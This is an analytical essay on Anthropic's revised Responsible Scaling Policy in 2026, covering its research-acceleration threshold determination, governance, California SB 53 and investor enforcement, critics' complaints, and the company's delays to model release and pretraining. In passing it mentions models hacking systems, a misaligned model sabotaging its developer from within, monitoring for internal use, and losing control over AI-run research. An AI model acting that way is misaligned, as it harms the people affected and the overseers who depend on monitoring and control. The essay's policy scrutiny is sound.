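The amendment took effect a week before the date the August Risk Report applied to. In that report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

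The figures were so close that the definition could easily have decided the answer. That makes the timing uncomfortable, but there is no evidence that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid a result it disliked. Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the stricter definition.

### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

The announcement came in Anthropic's share prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before it sells them shares. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage:

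1. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
2. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. This version also contained the warning that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
3. On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

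In the last version, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

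The MisAnthropic Statement appeared eight days after the determination. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on the policy page by 12 November. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic kept METR from publishing some material, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

It is unclear what the determination requires. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes "eyes on everything" monitoring, but the company reached the threshold before 1 January 2027, the Roadmap's target date for progress on that monitoring. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

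The rules on external review and delay depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that "crosses the threshold". This definition makes sense when a model can replace the research staff, but less so when the company meets the threshold through its overall pace, because no particular model has crossed it. Anthropic could then reasonably conclude that the compulsory external review does not apply yet.

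The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead applies slightly earlier, when Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. A determination based on future models may meet that condition, depending on how soon Anthropic expects them. But Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it seems unlikely to have that evidence. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had gone through a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'.

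The determination should matter more in the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, where Anthropic may have to admit that it falls short of the standards it recommends to the industry.

### What Anthropic promises without conditions

Several promises in version 3.4 apply whatever other companies do. Anthropic will:

- keep its ASL-3 protections, or replace them with measures at least as robust
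- publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms
- publish extra analyses between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks
- obtain an external review if the LTBT asks for one
- investigate reports that it has broken the policy, and protect the staff who make them
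- pay an outside party to check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures
- publish any new version of the policy by the day it takes effect

Only the promise about ASL-3 protections limits how Anthropic can run its models. The other promises mostly require the company to report, investigate or consult. Anthropic could release a new model that it had concluded carried a high risk of catastrophe without breaking any of these promises, as long as it kept the ASL-3 protections and was candid about the risk.

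Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also stated that it can pause when the policy doesn't require it to, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider" doing so. These statements clarify its intentions but add no duty. Its pause on general releases of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported on 30 November, shows how this freedom might work. Unless Anthropic had concluded that one of its competitor-contingent promises applied, version 3.4 did not require that pause, and the company could end it at any time.

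### The board, the trust and the founders

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves Risk Reports together with the chief executive, also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". When the policy's wording is unclear, as it is about what counts as a highly capable model, this executive decides what it means. The company's annual outside review does little to check those decisions, because it covers procedures and not the quality of the decisions.

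The board can overrule the executives, but it can also change the policy, so its control depends on the directors' commitment to the current text. The LTBT cannot veto an amendment, though some Risk Reports need its approval.

The trust's strongest power comes from its shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the October prospectus, the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. If the board ignored the RSP or severely weakened it, the trust could in principle replace those directors. That would be a drastic response to a disagreement over one clause, and a veto over amendments would be much easier to use.

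Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei sits on the board and Daniela Amodei chairs it. Mowshowitz infers from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with employees, they can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

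This arrangement protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who might want it to drop its safety policy. It offers much less protection if the founders want to loosen the policy, as Anthropic's leaders did in February 2026.

### Staff

Employees are the people most likely to notice a breach, and they can report one anonymously. The 200 or more people who see the complete Risk Report can also object if the public version omits too much.

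The reporting system can enforce only what the policy requires. Under version 2.2, an employee could have reported that Anthropic was running a model without its required safeguards. Under version 3.4, the chief executive may be allowed to approve much the same conduct where the ASL-3 rules don't apply, in which case an employee could still object but would have no breach to report.

### What California can enforce

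California's SB 53 makes a developer's published safety framework enforceable. But Anthropic notes in the RSP that it handles compliance with that law separately, so the enforceable document is its Frontier Compliance Framework rather than the RSP.

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most computationally demanding models. As enacted, it requires them to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company:

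- decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces that risk and checks whether its measures work
- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased model weights from theft
- manages the risks from using models internally

A company must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the authorities.

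SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is wider than the RSP's. In the RSP, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe dangers, such as threats to human existence. The law's definition includes certain single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The compliance framework therefore covers some risks that Anthropic has dropped from the RSP's thresholds, including cyberattacks and nuclear weapons.

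However, SB 53 doesn't say how strong Anthropic's thresholds and safeguards must be, only that the company must describe them. Anthropic can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any important change with a justification within 30 days. California could punish the company for breaking the framework while it was in force, but could not have used SB 53 to make Anthropic keep the RSP's old pause commitment.

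Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, so the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

SB 53 may apply to statements Anthropic makes under the RSP, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. A Risk Report that described safeguards Anthropic knew it didn't have could therefore be illegal. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which might cover an honest mistake like the February report's description of Anthropic's biological weapons filters.

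SB 53 is weakest on developers' internal use of their own models, where Anthropic thinks a misaligned model could first do the most damage. It requires developers to describe how they manage this risk and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet before a company's own researchers can use it.

The RSP doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic can use a powerful model internally and publish its analysis up to 30 days after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section on the reviews it carries out before internal deployment, but version 3.4 of the RSP doesn't specify what a review must find before the model can be used.

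GovAI describes policies like Anthropic's as a foundation for SB 53, but California's legislators adopted the idea of a published framework without the promise to stop.

### What investors can enforce

The share offering gave investors the right to sue over some of what Anthropic says about safety. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement about something important, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, such as a new Risk Report, they would usually have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

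Anthropic had stronger legal reasons to correct the prospectus than to update a voluntary policy page. This may help explain why the company revised its account of the research threshold twice in 15 days, and why investors learned of the November determination before Anthropic had announced it elsewhere.

A successful lawsuit would normally pay investors for their losses, but it would not make Anthropic pause or restore an old commitment. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements. The prospectus describes Anthropic's structure as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, which is probably too general to sue over. The determination about the threshold is more specific, but it is a judgement about the future, so investors would probably have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it or had misled them about its basis.

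Anthropic's clear warnings to investors make such a case harder still, because an investor who had read them could hardly complain later that the company had promised to stop alone. Zinner quotes the company telling investors that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own work as AI does more of it, in ways that people may find hard to understand and control. Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the pace of AI development by itself, apart from steps such as letting in outside evaluators.

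Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives shareholders another route to enforcement. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company can sue over that balance if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would have cost $30 billion, so the threshold is $2 million, which a few wealthy critics could afford.

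Shareholders who sued the directors would probably lose. Delaware courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Anthropic's argument about careless competitors would meet that test in most circumstances. Members of the public who own no shares cannot bring such a case, even though the company's purpose is to benefit them.

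Most shareholders also have little financial reason to want stricter safety rules. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as having told them that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors who bought shares on that basis are more likely to object to a long pause than to demand one.

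## How has Anthropic answered its critics, in argument and in conduct?

Anthropic appears not to have replied directly to the MisAnthropic Statement. It had answered some of the same complaints a month earlier, when Dario Amodei defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that he said had been commercially costly. Anthropic also held back powerful models twice in 2026, although the RSP probably didn't require it to. Both delays are good evidence that the company will give up some of its lead for safety. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a pause of a year or more, which the old policy might have required.

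### Before and after the Statement

In September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, an Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the industry should find "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" on the pace of releases.

That month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said he had become convinced of this only in the last few months, that is, after the February rewrite. The old pause commitment rested on much the same idea, but Amodei now wanted companies and governments to apply it together.

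Amodei's next essay appeared on 30 November, twelve days after the Statement. In it, he explains the "race to the top", his name for the strategy of showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

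Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes handling the tension, but that its record still supports the strategy.

### Calvin's nine complaints

The October argument began with a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices and someone leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had addressed details but missed the main objection.

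Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, was also dissatisfied. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes him as writing on 19 October that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He listed nine things the company had done over the past year that made him doubt what it stood for. Amodei replied at length two days later. The table is based on Mowshowitz's (2026) account of both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

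| Items | Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Anthropic has its own chip design team, $500 billion of computing deals, a model that "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, and huge internal spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business, and older than his call for a slower pace |
| 5 | Version 3 of the RSP abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop | Anthropic needs the flexibility |
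| 6 | A weaker compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use of models | Anthropic needs the flexibility |
| 7 | A letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration | Anthropic could have handled this better |
| 8 | Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after a White House accord on superintelligence | Anthropic could have handled this better |
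| 9 | The draft bill would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model | Anthropic could have handled this better |

Amodei responded courteously, praising Calvin's work and writing that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. He took responsibility for the last three items, though Mowshowitz read him as also saying that a company making the right trade-offs will still make some mistakes.

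Amodei made no such concession on the RSP. He assumes that the policy now binds Anthropic less, and argues that this is a good thing. The February 2026 change gave Anthropic the freedom to go ahead without having the protections in place. Flexibility would be a strong defence of a change in methods, because nobody in 2023 could have known which security measures or tests would work best three years later. But Anthropic already had that freedom from version 2.0, which replaced detailed lists of measures with general standards. To defend the 2026 change, Amodei needs the argument about careless competitors, and the appeal to flexibility adds little to it.

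### The list of costly decisions

Amodei's main reply was a list of his own. He named nine decisions from the same year that he said had helped safety at a commercial cost, and that in his view far outweighed Calvin's list:

- Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was unpopular.
- It put very strict biological safeguards on its models.
- It delayed the release of its Mythos models.
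- It published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay setting out proposals for regulation.
- It refused to drop its limits on military use in its dispute with the Pentagon.
- It supported export controls.
- It declined to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- It published long reports on its models and their risks.
- It gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he believes other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public can't easily see.

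Most of the list is irrelevant to the charge about pledges. Supporting export controls may show that Anthropic cares about more than revenue, which is relevant to whether it is "a safe AI company", but it doesn't restore a promise the company withdrew. The biological safeguards and the risk reports are more relevant because the RSP still requires versions of both. The safeguards also lost Anthropic some customers' goodwill. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

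The argument about the draft bill continued into December. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the AI law think tank LawAI, wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always talked sensibly about safety legislation but that it was time to judge the company by its actions. Amodei answered with another long post, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said the draft had gone too far in overriding state law, took responsibility for that, and admitted he had never read it. He added that he would have read every word twice if it had been a serious attempt to pass a law.

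As in October, Amodei was more willing to admit that Anthropic had carried something out badly than that its strategy was wrong. The February rewrite is part of the strategy, which may be why he hasn't conceded anything about it.

### Two delays without a pause commitment

Bullock's test is a fair one, and Anthropic's conduct in 2026 includes two cases that resemble a pause.

| | Mythos-class models | Next generation of models |
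|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic held back | General release, from February to June 2026 | The start of pretraining, from November 2026 to January 2027 or later |
| What went on | Use by a small group of cyberdefence partners and, apparently, the development of stronger models | Sales of existing models and, apparently, work on models already trained |
| What would end the delay | Stronger safeguards against cyberattacks | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress on security and alignment |
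| Did the RSP require it? | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. They were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so until June only partners working on cyberdefence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, in a passage that Constantin quotes. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Holding Mythos back therefore gave defenders a head start of some months, which was probably the most that one company could achieve.

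The delay restricted customers, but there is little sign that it slowed development. By August, Anthropic was reporting on Model 2, which was stronger than anything it sold, so it can't have stopped training for long. In this case Anthropic was worried about misuse by outsiders, and keeping the models from the public was a sensible response. Withholding them would have done much less to address the risk of a model sabotaging the company from within, or the speed of AI research.

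This case helps defenders of the new policy, because Anthropic's judgement dealt with a danger that the old rules did not cover. Version 2.2 of the RSP had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the old pause commitment would not have kept Mythos off the market on these grounds. Anthropic chose to do so anyway, at a real cost.

Amodei's date of February is also a little awkward for Anthropic, because it gave up the pause commitment that same month. Mythos probably wasn't the reason, since drafts of the rewrite were already months old. But Anthropic was already struggling to clear the weaker Claude Opus 4.6 under the old rule, which might have started to constrain the company within weeks if it had stayed in place.

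**The November delay.** News reports and Amodei's own account differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco described a pause on the general release of new advanced models, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also refers to a release. Amodei's passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is about pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

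Postponing pretraining is a stronger measure than the Mythos delay, because nobody can use, steal or lose control of a model that doesn't exist yet. It also follows the order Anthropic promised in 2023, in which protections come before training. Anthropic still sells its current models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. Most of the first group came from the teams that build and run Anthropic's models. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that the company is also replacing outside software components with its own code to make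 its models harder to steal. These changes may matter more than the six weeks because they will last longer.

Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and he called Anthropic's steps voluntary. The RSP's promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead probably didn't apply either, since Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

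The passage announcing the delay doesn't say what the higher standard is or who will decide whether Anthropic has met it. The company may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress in January, or it may start training on schedule. Outsiders will have no published test they can use to dispute the decision.

### Was the November delay real, and what did it cost?

A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the time and computing power on refining them anyway. The announcement doesn't rule this out. Another commenter thought it would be dangerous for Anthropic to make a false claim so publicly, because an employee would probably expose it. METR's staff inside the company may also be able to check the claim, if their agreement with Anthropic lets them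 investigate and publish what they find.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic's shares still rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reports. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have contributed, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any pause must scare off investors.

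Karnofsky had argued that some competitors would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. According to Deutscher, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. OpenAI is unlikely to have made that decision within hours, so Anthropic probably didn't cause it. But the decision shows that two leading developers were willing to slow down at the same time without a law or a treaty. It will take longer to find out whether the companies behind them used the time to catch up.

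### Can judgement replace the rule?

Defenders of Anthropic can say that its judgement now serves the same purpose as the old commitment, and perhaps serves it better. The company isn't known to have paused in the two and a half years when it had a rule requiring pauses, but it delayed models twice in the ten months around and after the rule's removal. However, its models were much more dangerous by then, so the comparison is somewhat biased against the rule.

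RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, thinks it is rational for Anthropic to ask everyone, itself included, to slow down, but not to stop alone unless it believes disaster is otherwise inevitable. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when another company does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

Under the same assumptions, a shorter delay could still be worthwhile. Suppose a delay would raise the chance to 90% (an invented figure) if Anthropic stayed in front, and that the chance would otherwise fall to 60%. If *p* is the probability of staying in front, the delay is worthwhile when 90*p* + 60(1 − *p*) is greater than 80, or when *p* is more than two-thirds. A company could easily meet that condition for a six-week delay but not for a three-year one. So someone who accepts RogerDearnaley's argument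 should expect Anthropic to take short pauses and refuse long ones, which fits what it has done so far.

That is also why the two delays can't show that judgement is an adequate replacement. A commitment matters most when the company would rather not keep it. In both cases, Anthropic had decided to wait, and it could have changed its mind at any time without breaking a promise. Outsiders also hear about the delays Anthropic chooses to announce, but they have no list of any occasions when its staff considered waiting and its leaders decided to go ahead.

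In his November essay, Amodei asked governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is close to Anthropic's old pause commitment, except that it would apply to everyone. Altman and Brockman proposed something similar. The essay partly answers the complaint that Anthropic says only regulation can solve the problem but does too little to bring regulation about.

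Amodei suggests that the law should make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Until then, Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days. The company can defend the difference with its usual argument about competitors, but a 14-day wait might not slow research much.

### What Anthropic's leaders say they believe

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. He argues that Anthropic falls short of its own leaders' stated views. This criticism is harder for the company to dismiss than one based on an outsider's estimate of the danger.

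After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed his comments and put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, City AM reported. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but worried about recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing advanced models, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers kept developing AI. According to RogerDearnaley, Amodei has publicly estimated the chance of disaster at 15–25%.

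In most industries, a company whose managers believed this about their product would stop making it. Amodei replies in the November essay that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice." If he is right, a careful company can believe the danger is large and still be justified in continuing, provided its presence reduces that danger.

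But by this argument, Anthropic's choices must also meet a high standard. Calvin's list is largely about whether they do, and its fourth item, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, concerns the process that worries Hubinger most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but hardly argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

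Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees with Amodei about how much time the right choices would take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. By that standard, a six-week delay is useful mainly as a signal.

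Amodei calls a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits would be great. He adds that if Anthropic stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop".

Those three words don't depend on what any competitor does, so in that respect they go further than the RSP's current promises to delay. But their condition is far harder to meet than the old one. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop if its protections weren't ready, whereas under Amodei's sentence it would stop if its leaders lost faith in the whole project, and a 10% risk of extinction evidently isn't enough for that. Amodei says he hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time, but Anthropic had not added them to the RSP by 2 December.
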